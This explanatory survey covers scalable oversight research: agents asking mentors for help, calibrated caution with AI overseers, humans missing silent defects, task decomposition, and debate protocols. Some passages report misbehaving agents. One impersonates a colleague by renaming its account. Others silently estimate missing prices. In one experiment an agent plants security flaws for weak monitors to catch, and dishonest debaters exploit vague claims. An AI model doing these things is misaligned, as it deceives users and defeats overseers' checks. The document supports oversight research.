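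The remedy is to make the agent stop and ask first. Magentic-UI, an interface for supervising agents that use a web browser, requires the user's approval before an irreversible action such as a payment. But someone has to decide which actions need approval. Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated company that had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where to find some code. Instead of looking Turner up, it renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else and spent its remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. A list of actions that need approval might well include payments but leave out renaming an account.

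*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies the harder case in which any action could be catastrophic. At each step, the agent sees a situation and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows it what to do. Each action's payoff is the chance, between 0 and 1, of avoiding catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened yet. The agent tries to maximise the product of these payoffs, which is its chance of avoiding catastrophe over the whole run.

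Multiplying payoffs across steps makes small risks matter, because an agent that is 99.9% safe at each step has only a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 steps. Theories of learning more often add payoffs and require only that the average shortfall go to zero, which allows any number of mistakes as long as they become rare. Here, the total chance of catastrophe has to stay close to the mentor's.

If μ(*x*, *y*) is the payoff of action *y* in situation *x*, the agent's regret after *T* steps is

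regret = ∏ μ(*x*, mentor's action) − ∏ μ(*x*, agent's action),

where each product runs over all *T* steps. The agent never observes the payoffs and learns only from the mentor's answers. It therefore needs some way to carry an answer over to new situations. Plaut and colleagues assume that copying what the mentor did in a similar situation is nearly as safe as doing what the mentor would do in this one. The possible loss is at most a constant *L* times the distance between the two situations.

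#### Why similarity is not enough

Even with this assumption, an agent that asks on a share of its steps that shrinks toward zero can be almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would have avoided. Plaut and colleagues prove this by constructing a world in which situations are points on a line, divided into many short sections. In each section, a coin toss decides which of two actions is perfectly safe. Asking about one section reveals nothing about the others.

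Suppose there are 10,000 sections and a million steps, and the agent asks 1,000 times. It gets no answers for at least 9,000 sections, so it has to guess there and will be wrong about half the time. If *L* is 1, each wrong guess adds a risk of one in 40,000 on average. The agent makes about 450,000 wrong guesses, so its chance of surviving them all is about one in 77,000, whereas the mentor would have been certain to survive.

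#### When the agent can stop asking

The agent can do much better if it knows that the mentor's policy belongs to a sufficiently simple class. A common measure of simplicity is the VC dimension, which is the size of the largest set of situations in which the policies in the class can produce every possible combination of two actions. Suppose each policy in the class is to brake if an obstacle is nearer than some distance, and only that distance is unknown. Some of these policies brake for a given obstacle and others don't, but none brakes for the farther of two obstacles and not the nearer, so the VC dimension is 1. In the world of coin tosses, the VC dimension equals the number of sections, which grows without limit.

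Plaut and colleagues prove that both regret and the rate of asking can go to zero if the VC dimension is finite and the situations the agent meets aren't too concentrated on particular points. If an adversary can pick the exact situations, the proof requires a stricter measure, the Littlestone dimension, to be finite.

The algorithm combines random queries with a check for unfamiliar situations. It gives each candidate policy a weight, asks the mentor what to do at random moments, and reduces the weight of policies that disagree with the answer. At other times, it picks a policy with probability proportional to its weight. Before following that policy, it checks whether the mentor has recommended the same action in a nearby situation, and asks for help if not. The random queries make mistakes infrequent, and the check limits how bad each mistake can be.

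The guarantee can take a very long time to have any effect. If *n* numbers describe each situation, the bound on the share of steps on which the agent asks for help shrinks roughly as *T*^(−1/(4*n* + 2)), where *T* is the number of steps in the run. Halving the bound requires a run 64 times longer when *n* = 1 and about four trillion times longer when *n* = 10. An agent might need less help in practice than the bound allows, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this.

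Plaut and colleagues left open whether an agent could earn a high reward while asking for help less and less often if its actions also affect what it encounters next. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025), by Plaut and other co-authors, proves that it can, under standard learning assumptions and with a similar way of transferring knowledge between situations.

#### The mentor's own mistakes

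Regret in the 2024 paper measures how much worse the agent does than the mentor, not how far it falls short of perfect safety. If the mentor's choices carry a one-in-10,000 risk of catastrophe at each step, the mentor has a 63% chance of causing one over 10,000 steps. An agent that copies the mentor perfectly has the same risk and zero regret.

In the model, the mentor can make mistakes but always gives the same answer in the same situation, so every mistake is systematic. The agent learns each mistake, applies it to similar situations and gradually stops asking about them. Plaut and colleagues say that high-stakes applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better to avoid an application if no such mentor exists.

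### Adjusting caution after each failure

Some failures are tolerable if they are rare enough, and a system can then learn how cautious to be from its own record. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, propose a method for this. At each step the agent proposes several actions and scores them by its own preferences. One of them is a cautious baseline, such as doing nothing or deferring to someone else. A group of overseers, which may be weaker AI models, then scores every action too. The penalty for action *a* is the total difference between the overseers' scores *q* for that action and for the baseline *a*₀:

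Δ(*a*) = Σ |*q*(*a*) − *q*(*a*₀)|.

The system takes the action with the highest *U*(*a*) − *λ*Δ(*a*), where *U* is the agent's own score and *λ* is the current level of caution. Because the penalty uses absolute differences, it also applies to actions the overseers consider better than the baseline.

After each action, the system observes a loss *ℓ* between 0 and 1 and changes *λ* by *η*(*ℓ* − *α*), where *α* is the failure rate the supervisor will accept and *η* is the step size. Suppose *α* is 5% and *η* is 0.1. A complete failure raises *λ* by 0.095 and a success lowers it by 0.005, so it takes 19 successes to cancel out one failure. This keeps failures to about one in 20. Overman and Bayati prove that after *N* actions the average loss is at most

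*α* + ((*λ*\* − *λ*₀)/*η* + 1)/*N*,

where *λ*₀ is the initial level of caution and *λ*\* is the level at which the system always chooses the baseline. If these are 0 and 1, the limit in this example is 6% after 1,100 actions. It holds even if an adversary chooses the situations, but it requires a baseline that never causes any loss.

The system can still block harmful actions when the overseers are somewhat wrong. If the errors in their scores add up to at most *s*, they shift the penalty by at most 2*s*, because each overseer scores both the action and the baseline. Suppose accurate scores would give every harmful action a penalty of at least 1, and no action is worth more than 1 point above the baseline to the agent. Then *λ* = 1 is enough to block all harmful actions if the scores are accurate. With *s* = 0.2, the smallest penalty could fall to 0.6, so blocking them might take *λ* = 1.67.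 Once *s* reaches 0.5, as it would with ten overseers who are each wrong by 0.05, the penalty for a harmful action could be zero. This argument then guarantees that harmful actions are blocked only if the agent always chooses the baseline.

Overman and Bayati show that if errors in the reported losses are random and average out to zero, their effect fades as the number of actions grows. But if people consistently under-report losses, the true failure rate can stay above the target by as much as they under-report, however many actions there are.

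Overman and Bayati tested the method on 300 real software problems. An AI agent wrote three solutions to each, and about half the time it had secret instructions to plant a security flaw in the most thorough one. Ten weaker models scored the solutions, each seeing only four random files of the surrounding code. With a 5% target, the system picked a flawed solution 5.0% of the time and solved 14.3% of the problems. Always taking the cautious option solved 12.0%. Ignoring the overseers solved 29.0%, but picked a flawed solution for 55.0%.

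In the test, the experimenters could give the method accurate feedback because they knew where the flaws were, but supervisors usually won't know. Overman and Bayati also note that controlling a long-run failure rate is poorly suited to extremely rare catastrophes. The method becomes more cautious after a failure, which doesn't help if the first failure is fatal.

### Whether people notice the problem

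Under all these rules, a person eventually has to judge something and may not see what is wrong with it. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people supervise an agent on programming tasks. The code was sometimes correct, sometimes had a defect that caused a visible failure, and sometimes had a silent defect that passed the automatic checks. People readily identified the visible failures. They often missed the silent defects while feeling highly confident, because they ran generic checks that couldn't expose the problem or misread the evidence they had.

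A long run of good work makes this harder. One of the 12 people whom Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed beforehand described checking an AI's output at first, then stopping once it seemed to be doing a good job. Someone who makes 300 random checks of work that is 1% faulty will see about 297 good items and three bad ones.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people using Magentic-UI. One task in the first study was to find how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. In six, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Only three of those users noticed, and none of the three found the correct answer. An estimate like this would not normally trigger a request for approval, since nothing irreversible has happened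 yet.

In the second study, users judged each finished answer with the help of one of three kinds of summary. They correctly assessed 39% of the wrong answers when they had a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% when they had text with links to evidence, and 65% when they had a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each kind of summary came with different questions, so the ranking is uncertain. Users who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable.

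If 1% of an agent's work is faulty, 300 random checks have a 95% chance of exposing at least one fault when people recognise every fault they see, but only a 79% chance when they recognise 52% of them. The 79% figure assumes that the misses are independent, which is doubtful if the way the agent presents its work makes wrong answers look reasonable.

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues designed a new interface based on the list of requirements and assumptions. Users found errors faster with it but were not meaningfully more accurate. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right, so a supervisor who sought second opinions only when in doubt would have been less likely to seek one.

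## Breaking a hard question into questions a person can answer

The Magentic-UI users who worked from a list of requirements and assumptions had several small questions to answer in place of one large one. Replacing a hard question with easier ones whose answers together settle it is called decomposition. A researcher could split up the caffeine review like this:

- Does caffeine improve learning in college students?
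  - Which of the 400 studies belong in the review?
    - Did study 37 assign its students at random?
    - Did it measure final exam performance after at least six weeks?
    - How many students dropped out, and from which group?
    - Given those answers, does it have a clear methodological flaw?
  - What do the remaining studies show when pooled?
  - Why do their results differ?

Asking four questions about each study requires 1,600 answers before anyone pools the results. Most query budgets are far smaller than that, so two proposals from 2018 use AI systems to answer most of the questions.

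### Iterated amplification

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed iterated amplification. A person receives a question, asks copies of an AI system several smaller questions, and uses the replies to write an answer. The system then trains on these answers until it can produce similar ones by itself, and the person starts again with the improved system.

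At first the system's replies are useless, so the person can give good answers only to questions they can answer alone. Once the system has learned to answer those, the person can use it to answer slightly harder ones. In the caffeine review, the system might first learn to find dropout figures, then to judge whether a study is flawed, and later to choose which studies to keep. If every question splits into ten smaller ones, three levels deep, one answer depends on the answers to 1,000 of the smallest questions, although the person never deals with more than ten at a time.

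To save human time, a second model learns to imitate how a person chooses the smaller questions and combines the replies. It then does most of this work, while people keep supplying new examples.

Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five kinds of puzzle, such as finding the shortest route through a network of 64 points. A system trained this way learned to solve them almost as quickly as one trained on the correct answers. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 examples of how to split a question, whereas ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers. But a hand-written program did the splitting, so the tests did not measure whether people can split up real problems.

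The person doesn't have to split the question efficiently. Working with ten copies of the system, they only have to do somewhat better than one copy alone for the system to learn something. Christiano and colleagues give the example of comparing two designs for a city's transit system by asking separately about usefulness, cost and risk. Weighing these against each other takes value judgements, which the system is supposed to learn from how the person combines the answers. It would also learn any mistakes the person regularly makes in combining them.

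### Recursive reward modelling

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger et al., 2018) proposed recursive reward modelling, which uses decomposition to evaluate work that is too hard for a person to judge unaided. People first train an assistant on a task they can judge, using a reward model fitted to their feedback. The assistant then helps them judge a harder task, which lets them train a more capable system, and the process repeats.

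One of their examples is an AI system that writes fantasy novels. Reading and assessing every draft would take far too long, so assistants help the user rate the novel by summarising the plot, checking the grammar and describing how the characters develop. For the caffeine review, one assistant could extract dropout figures and another could check the statistics.

The method relies on work being easier to evaluate than to produce, as when scientists review papers they could not have written. The parts of the evaluation must also cover everything that matters. Leike and colleagues warn that if nobody assesses some aspect of the work, training may push that aspect in an arbitrary direction. If no assistant looks at dropout, for instance, training won't penalize the system for keeping studies that lost half their students. They suggest that one system could propose how to split up the evaluation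 and another could point out what the proposal omits. They left open whether one assistant's mistakes would lead to larger mistakes in the next system.

### Judging the parts without seeing the whole

Both methods assume that the judge is competent to answer each of the smallest questions, and that the answers can be combined without anyone seeing the whole. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) shows how the second assumption can fail. The team trained versions of GPT-3, an early large language model, to summarise short passages of a novel, then to summarise those summaries, until one summary covered the whole book.

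During training, people judged each summary only against the text it summarized, which was a passage from the book at the lowest level and a set of summaries at every level above. Having them read whole books instead would have cost more than 50 times as much per judgement. For the final test, people read 40 popular books from 2020 in full. They gave just over 5% of the best model's summaries a score of 6 out of 7, but on average its summaries were much worse than those written by people.

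Some mistakes arose because the model saw too little of the text. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the main character's hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that this is an invitation to dance, but the model saw only the passage and reported a marriage proposal. A judge who saw only that passage might well have approved. Wu and colleagues also point out that some information doesn't belong to any one part. A detail in a mystery may turn out to matter only at the end, and resentment may build through moments too minor for any chapter summary.

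The caffeine review could go wrong in the same way if two papers report the same trial. A judge who reads one paper at a time would rightly find no flaw in either, and the review would count the same students twice.

### How small errors add up

Wu and colleagues found that summaries of whole books got lower ratings than the summaries at any of the steps that produced them, because mistakes at each level carried over into the next. In the simplest model of this effect, a conclusion holds only if *n* answers are all correct. If each answer is independently correct with probability *p*, all of them are correct with probability *p*^*n*.

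For a conclusion that depends on 1,000 answers, the chances are:

| Each judge is right | One judge per question | Majority of three | Majority of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% of the time | 37% | 99.7% | over 99.9% |
| 99% of the time | 0.004% | 74% | 99% |
| 95% of the time | almost zero | 0.07% | 31% |

If judges are right 99% of the time and one judge answers each question, the conclusion is almost certain to fail. Asking three judges each question raises the chance of success to 74% but requires 2,000 extra answers.

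That gain disappears if every judge gets the same 1% of questions wrong, because the chance then stays at 0.004% however large the panel is. Even if only a tenth of the mistakes are shared, all the judges give the same wrong answer to one question in 1,000, and no panel can raise the chance above 37%.

Voting can work extremely well when errors are close to random. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes MAKER, an AI system that solved a puzzle requiring over a million moves without making an error. MAKER called a language model separately for each move, repeated each call, and chose the move by voting among the answers. A few moves took notably more rounds of voting than the rest, which the paper calls a possible cause for concern. If the model's most common answer had been wrong at even one step, voting would have selected the wrong move.

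Many conclusions can still hold when some answers are wrong. Suppose the caffeine review keeps 40 studies, and four of them have a flaw that overstates caffeine's benefit by five exam marks. The average benefit is then only half a mark too high. But if judges always overlook that flaw and 20 of the 40 studies have it, the average is two and a half marks too high.

### Judges who saw one step of an argument

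The research organisation Ought (2020) tested decomposition with human judges in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was either very likely true or very likely false. The expert then argued for the claim with several subclaims, each backed by quotations from the review. A second expert added quotations meant to undermine each step.

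Each judge saw one step, without the review or the rest of the argument, and estimated how likely the claim in that step was to be true given the evidence for it. Some judges saw a subclaim with its quotations. Others saw the main claim with its subclaims and had to assume the subclaims were true. The procedure accepted the main claim only if the judges found every step likely to be valid.

The analysis covered 49 arguments, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones, with 207 steps in total. Ought collected 2,722 judgements on these arguments and simpler versions of them, with at least four judges for every step.

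Judges who saw only the main claim did no better than chance, so they couldn't guess the answers without evidence. With the full arguments, the best version of the procedure accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and only one of the 25 false ones. A shorter version, in which judges saw the main claim with quotations, did about as well, so the experiment didn't show that the extra level of splitting helped.

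However, Ought chose the rule for combining the judges' estimates after seeing the data, and the results depended heavily on that choice. The best rule rejected a step if roughly the lowest estimate was below 23%, which came close to letting the most sceptical judge decide. Under a rule that required the middle estimate to be above 75%, only 55% of the verdicts were right.

This sensitivity arose partly because judges gave widely different estimates for the same step. Requiring every step to pass made true claims even more likely to be rejected. If judges recognise a valid step 80% of the time, a true claim with four steps has only a 41% chance of acceptance.

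Judges also tended to believe what they read. For most steps their average estimate was above 50%, even when the expert who wrote the claim considered it false. Averaging their estimates would therefore have led the procedure to accept more false claims. The error was systematic, so adding judges would not have removed it.

Ought examined the mistakes under one intermediate rule, which accepted nine false claims and rejected 12 true ones. For eight of the nine false claims, judges did not notice that key evidence was missing. The second expert could reply only with quotations, which cannot show that something is absent.

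Other quotations misled judges because they left out context from the review. One false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. In the supporting quotations, Ebert called the activists "rich kids" and "brats" to say they were immature. The rest of the review made clear that they were older, for instance by mentioning that one was a college graduate, but those hints were scattered and hard to fit into a short quotation.

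Mistakes by the experts who wrote the arguments contributed to eight of the 12 rejections of true claims. In other cases the evidence was real but spread over whole paragraphs. For example, a review can make it obvious that the critic liked a film even though no single sentence shows it.

Ought described the work as exploratory and listed many flaws. For example, its own staff wrote both the claims and the arguments, and some judges saw more than one step of the same argument. Ought hoped that larger trees of claims would do better. In a later comment on Owain Evans's announcement of the results, Wei Dai wrote that the experiments did not seem very conclusive and that there seemed to be no more recent update.

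### Later experiments

Decomposition has worked better where people can see the whole and test the result. In *Learning Task Decomposition to Assist Humans in Competitive Programming*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had 30 programmers spend a total of 177 hours repairing faulty AI-written solutions to competition problems. Some of the programs were unchanged. An AI model had split others into smaller functions and described what each was for. It had learned how to do this from records of which splits had helped people before.

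Splitting the programs raised the share that non-experts repaired completely from 30% to 63%, slightly above the 57% that experts repaired without splitting. With splitting, experts repaired 90%. The programmers could check their repairs against example tests, but Ought's judges had no way to find out whether they were right.

Some ways of splitting a program helped much more than others, but people who had to predict which of two versions would be easier to repair were right 49.5% of the time, no better than chance. GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, was right 62.5% of the time after seeing examples from earlier repairs. People's poor predictions are a concern for iterated amplification, which at first relies on a person to choose the smaller questions.

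Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, had a small OpenAI model divide each question into about nine parts, answer them, and pass the parts where it was least confident to people with no special expertise. The model then combined all the answers. The researchers tried this on the questions where the model's initial confidence was lowest.

Accuracy rose by 25 points on questions about long texts and by 10 points on questions that required searching for facts. It fell by almost 42 points on a set of graduate-level science questions. The test had only 122 questions from eight sources, so each figure comes from a small sample.

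Splitting the question made no difference on three sets of questions about detecting deception. Xu and colleagues found that the model had divided up the topic of the conversation instead of the question about it. If an AI system had been giving gardening advice, people got questions about gardening but none about whether the system was behaving suspiciously. Leike and colleagues had warned about this kind of gap.

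Wu and colleagues wrote in 2021 that it was an open problem which tasks can be usefully split up, and *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) still describes it as open.

### Answers that can't simply be added up

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) raise two objections that would apply even if nobody left out a question. They discuss plans to have AI systems do much of the research on whether the next AI system is safe. This research would produce an estimate of the probability that the new system is secretly pursuing its own goals. They doubt that people could check this estimate by splitting it into parts, even if the AI systems doing the research were not trying to deceive anyone.

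Their first objection is that some of the parts will still require judgement. One part might be how much an experiment on a specially trained model reveals about a different, more capable one. Experts can disagree about that, and a wrong answer could invalidate any assessment that relies on the experiment. In the caffeine review, someone still has to decide how much dropout counts as a clear flaw.

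The second objection is that the answers can be hard to combine. If a conclusion follows logically from ten statements, a supervisor can check the statements one at a time. But an overall safety estimate has to combine many pieces of uncertain evidence, which may all be wrong for the same reason. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten research papers that each suggest a new system is safe but all rest on the same theory of how AI systems behave. Someone who treats the papers as independent will be much too confident that the system is safe.

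An example with two caffeine studies shows the effect. Suppose that before reading them, a researcher thinks it equally likely that caffeine helps students and that it doesn't. If caffeine helps, a study will always show a benefit. If it doesn't, a study will still show one 20% of the time, because students who know they have had caffeine may try harder. A positive result is therefore five times as likely if caffeine helps, so one positive study raises the probability that it helps from 50% to 5/6, or 83%.

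If the two studies err independently, a second positive result multiplies the odds by five again, to 25 to 1, or 96%. But if both studies used the same students, so that either both report a false benefit or neither does, the second result leaves the probability at 83%. Ten such studies would also leave it at 83%, but a researcher who assumed they were independent would put the odds at almost ten million to one.

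The review could be wrong even if a judge assessed each of these studies correctly, because the studies may share a weakness. Checking every pair of 40 studies would take 780 comparisons, and Bowkis and colleagues add that a group of papers can depend on one another even when no two of them are correlated. The people who review the papers may also share biases, as members of a panel can, and AI systems with the same training may repeat one another's mistakes. Relying on a few key papers would make the evidence easier to combine, but the result would then depend on who chose them.

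### How much easier the parts have to be

Bowkis and colleagues accept that decomposition is still useful if people can judge each part more reliably than the whole. They consider how far this is true of AI safety research an open question.

If every part of a question must be answered correctly, splitting it up helps only when the parts are much easier than the whole. Suppose a judge who looks at an entire argument is right 60% of the time. Splitting the argument into five parts is an improvement only if the judge is right on each part more than about 90% of the time. With 1,000 parts, the judge must be right on each more than about 99.95% of the time.

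*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) gives an example where several small checks work better than one large one. An AI system claims to have multiplied two large matrices (tables of numbers). A person can check the result by redoing the multiplication, or by spending the same total effort on five quick random tests. Each test, done correctly, exposes a wrong result at least half the time. The example assumes the person has a 93.8% chance of doing the full multiplication correctly and about a 99.1% chance of doing each quick test correctly.

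Under these assumptions, the chance of accepting a wrong result could be as high as 6.2% with the full multiplication, but at most 3.3% with the five tests. However, the tests are more likely to reject a correct result, because a mistake in any one of them is enough to reject it. They accept at least 91.1% of correct results, compared with at least 93.8% for the full check. The advantage of splitting the check also depends on how hard the full check is. If it were half as hard, it would accept at most 3.4% of wrong results and at least 96.6% of correct ones, and there would be little reason to split it.

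The quick tests do well partly because each one can detect an error anywhere in the result, whereas a question about one caffeine study can only detect an error in that study. If the supervisor can ask only ten such questions, their value depends on who chooses them, because an AI system trying to get its review approved could choose ten studies with nothing wrong.

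## Using two opposing systems to find the step a person should check

A supervisor can have a second AI system, rewarded for exposing the first system's mistakes, choose which parts of the first system's work a person checks, instead of leaving that choice to the first system. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training AI systems in opposing pairs so that people could supervise work too complicated for them to judge directly. In this procedure, called debate, two systems take turns making short statements about a question, up to a set limit. A human judge then decides which system gave the most true and useful information. One system's gain is the other's loss, and the systems train by playing against copies of themselves.

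Suppose one system reviews 400 studies and concludes that caffeine improves learning. Its opponent replies that most of the effect comes from study 37, which lost a third of its students. The first system answers that study 37 accounted for the missing students, and the opponent points to a table in the study that counts only those who took the exam. The judge now only has to check that table instead of reading all 400 studies.

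Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2023) compare debate with the board game Go. No human player could have told AlphaZero which moves to make, but it reached superhuman strength by playing itself, because it is easy to tell who won a finished game. Debate is meant to make the winner of an argument as easy to recognise.

### How much a debate can settle

The theoretical case for debate comes from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory a computer needs to solve them. A judge who only reads a proposed solution can settle problems in the class NP, whose solutions can be checked quickly. According to *AI safety via debate*, a judge with the same limits can settle any problem in the class PSPACE if both debaters play perfectly. PSPACE contains every problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, even if the calculation takes an extremely long time.

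A debate can cover such a long calculation by repeatedly halving it. Suppose two systems disagree about the result of a million-step calculation. One states what the computer's memory contains halfway through. The other says whether the mistake comes before or after that point, and they repeat the process on the half it names. After 20 rounds, one step is left for the judge to check.

A calculation of 2^300 steps would need only 300 rounds. But an honest debater would have to know the state, at the halfway point, of a calculation that no computer could finish. The 2018 result avoids this difficulty by assuming that the debaters have unlimited computing power.

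### Questioning copies that can't confer

*Writeup* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues) describes debates from late 2019 in which people argued about tricky physics questions before judges who weren't experts. Arguments were limited to 250 characters, so a dishonest debater could make a vague claim and later give it whatever meaning was convenient. In the caffeine review, a debater could say "few students dropped out" and take "few" to mean 5% when the argument is about the study's quality, then 30% once someone produces the figures.

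Their remedy was cross-examination, which means questioning separate copies of a debater that can't see each other's answers. An opponent can go back to a copy saved just after the vague claim and ask what "few" means. That copy has no information about which part of the argument the opponent will attack, so it can't tailor its answer. A dishonest debater must either settle every detail in advance, which gives the opponent fixed claims to attack, or risk contradicting itself.

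Human debaters can only approximate this, for instance by playing in teams of two. With a language model, removing the later messages from its input is enough. In theory, cross-examination extends the problems debate can handle from PSPACE to NEXP, a class that includes problems whose solutions may be exponentially long.

### One disputed step in the caffeine review

Brown-Cohen and colleagues turned cross-examination into a very short procedure. One system, the writer, carries out the task and records every step. The other, the critic, challenges one step as incorrect. The judge checks only that step. If it is correct, the writer wins; otherwise, the critic does.

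For the caffeine review, the writer's record might contain 1,600 answers about the 400 studies, with supporting quotations and the calculations that pool the results. Suppose the only wrong answer is that study 212 has no clear methodological flaw. An honest critic carries out the same review, compares its results with the record and points to study 212. The judge spends half an hour on that study and rejects the review. If all the answers had been right, the critic would have lost whichever one it chose. Ten random checks would have found the wrong answer less than 1% of the time.

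Both systems have to predict what a judge would say at every step, but their predictions take no human time, so only the final check counts against the query budget. Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose running the same debate without people after training, and trusting the writer's output unless the critic points to a flaw.

Under this procedure, a writer that reaches the right conclusion still loses if it makes a single mistake along the way. The theorem assumes that an honest writer predicts the judge's answers perfectly. Brown-Cohen and colleagues concede that this may overestimate what AI systems can do, and they leave open whether approximate predictions would be enough.

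### Limiting the work on both sides

A procedure of this kind must guarantee completeness, meaning that the judge usually accepts true claims, and soundness, meaning that the judge rarely accepts false ones. If judges always give the same answer to the same question, the writer-and-critic procedure provides both with certainty.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues call the method doubly-efficient debate because it limits the work of both the honest debater and the judge. If the task takes *T* steps, an honest writer or critic needs roughly *T* log *T* steps of computing, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The result covers tasks of polynomial length, meaning that *T* grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. A review of 4,000 studies would take the two systems somewhat more than ten times as long as a review of 400, but the judge would still check only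 one step.

The result depends on having two competing systems, because the classical theorems about checking a single system's proof fail when some steps are answers from a person treated as a black box.

### When judges give different answers

In the version of the procedure that handles random answers, the writer records the probability that a rater would see a clear flaw in a study. A random draw with that probability then decides how the review continues.

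Each side picks a number between 0 and 1 for the draw, and the procedure adds the two and keeps only the fractional part. Suppose the writer puts the probability of a flaw at 0.75 and the numbers are 0.62 and 0.85. Their sum is 1.47, which leaves 0.47, and because this is below 0.75, the review treats the study as flawed. Separate copies choose the numbers without seeing each other's choice, so the draw is fair as long as at least one side picks at random.

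The critic can stop the debate at any step and dispute the writer's probability. Many raters then answer the question. The writer wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to 3/4, and otherwise the critic wins.

The required closeness depends on how much small errors can add up. A dishonest writer might shade hundreds of probabilities by amounts too small to detect and still change the conclusion. The theorem therefore assumes that the task is *K*-Lipschitz, which limits the effect of such changes. Let *p*(*q*) be the probability that the actual judges say yes to question *q*, and *p*′(*q*) the probability for any other set of judges. The condition is

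|P(final yes with *p*) − P(final yes with *p*′)| < *K* × (largest |*p*(*q*) − *p*′(*q*)| over all questions).

If *K* is 2, shifting every probability by up to one percentage point changes the chance of a final yes by less than two points.

Some reviews are far more sensitive than others to small changes in how raters answer. Suppose a conclusion requires a yes to all of 400 questions, and every rater would say yes to each. If the probability of a yes to each question drops from 100% to 99.9%, the chance of 400 yeses drops to 67%, and *K* has to be about 400. If the conclusion needs a yes to only a majority of 401 questions, and 90% of raters would say yes to each, *K* is just over 2. The number of human answers grows with *K*², so the procedure saves effort on long tasks only if *K* is well below the square root of the number of steps.

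### A constant of 20 million

The number of answers doesn't grow with the length of the task, but it is enormous. The published procedure sets *d* = 150*K* and asks for 192 × *d*² × ln 100 answers about the disputed step. With *K* = 1, that is

192 × 150² × 4.605 ≈ 19.9 million.

At half an hour per answer, settling one dispute about a caffeine study would take about 5,000 years of full-time work. With *K* = 2, it would take four times as long.

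Much of this comes from the precision the theorem requires. When *K* = 1, the share of raters who see a flaw has to be within 1/600 of the writer's probability. Even an opinion poll would need about 350,000 people to measure an evenly split opinion that precisely with 95% confidence.

The constants in the proof are also not optimised. Replacing one inequality with a sharper standard one, Hoeffding's inequality, reduces the number from 19.9 million to 3.3 million without changing the rest of the argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues wrote a version of the proof for Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. The Lean version uses different constants, which they advise readers to trust if in doubt.

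Even with all these answers, the guarantee is fairly weak. A debate accepts a true claim at least 60% of the time and a false one at most 40% of the time. Taking the majority outcome of repeated debates improves these odds, but reaching 99% takes about 130 debates, and any of them could end in a dispute that needs millions more answers.

A supervisor could ask only ten raters and accept a rougher match. But if opinion is evenly split, ten answers estimate the true share only to within about 30 percentage points, and the theorem no longer applies.

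### A million gates and 23 bits

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, instead measure the judge's effort by debate query complexity, the smallest number of bits (zeros and ones) that a judge has to read to decide a debate correctly. They represent the task as a circuit of gates that each turn two bits into one. An AND gate, for example, outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1.

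The writer records the output of every gate, and the critic gives the number of a gate whose recorded output is wrong. The judge reads that number, the gate's recorded output and its two inputs. If the record shows an AND gate turning a 1 and a 0 into a 1, the critic wins. For a circuit with *s* gates, the judge reads at most

log₂(*s*) + 3

bits. A circuit of about a million gates (2^20) therefore needs at most 23, of which 20 are the pointer to the disputed gate. Making the circuit a million times larger adds only another 20.

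There is little room for improvement. If the correct answer depends on all *n* bits of the input, the judge has to read at least about log₂(*n*) of them, and choosing which ones to read at random hardly lowers that minimum. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also prove that the problems a debate can settle efficiently are exactly those for which the number of bits the judge has to read grows no faster than the logarithm of the input's length.

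However, these theorems assume a judge who never makes mistakes. An AND gate is easy to check, but people can be wrong about whether a study has a clear flaw. Because the verdict depends on one step, a mistake there reverses it, and a dishonest debater has an incentive to steer the dispute towards a step that people tend to get wrong. The theorems also assume debaters with unlimited computing power. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list debaters with limited computing power and questions about human values among the open problems.

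Bits are also a poor measure of a person's time. The judge might need a few seconds to read the number 212 but half an hour to read the study it refers to.

### Why the full record may be too long

In doubly-efficient debate, an honest critic can always find a mistake because the writer has recorded every step in a form a person could check. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, by Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), explains that a programmer would have to record how and why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance.

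Some records would be too long to produce. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a post about extending the 2023 results, considers a language model that has learned from its training data how to solve a problem quickly. Justifying the answer to a person might take a number of steps comparable to the size of the whole training set.

The natural remedy is to justify only the steps in dispute. Suppose the writer solves a problem in 1,000 steps, and justifying each one to a person would take another 1,000. A full record would have about a million steps. If the critic picks one of the original steps and the writer justifies only that one, the writer produces only 2,000. Repeating this over several levels would reduce the number further, but the method works only if the critic can tell which step to pick.

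### Flaws that neither system can find

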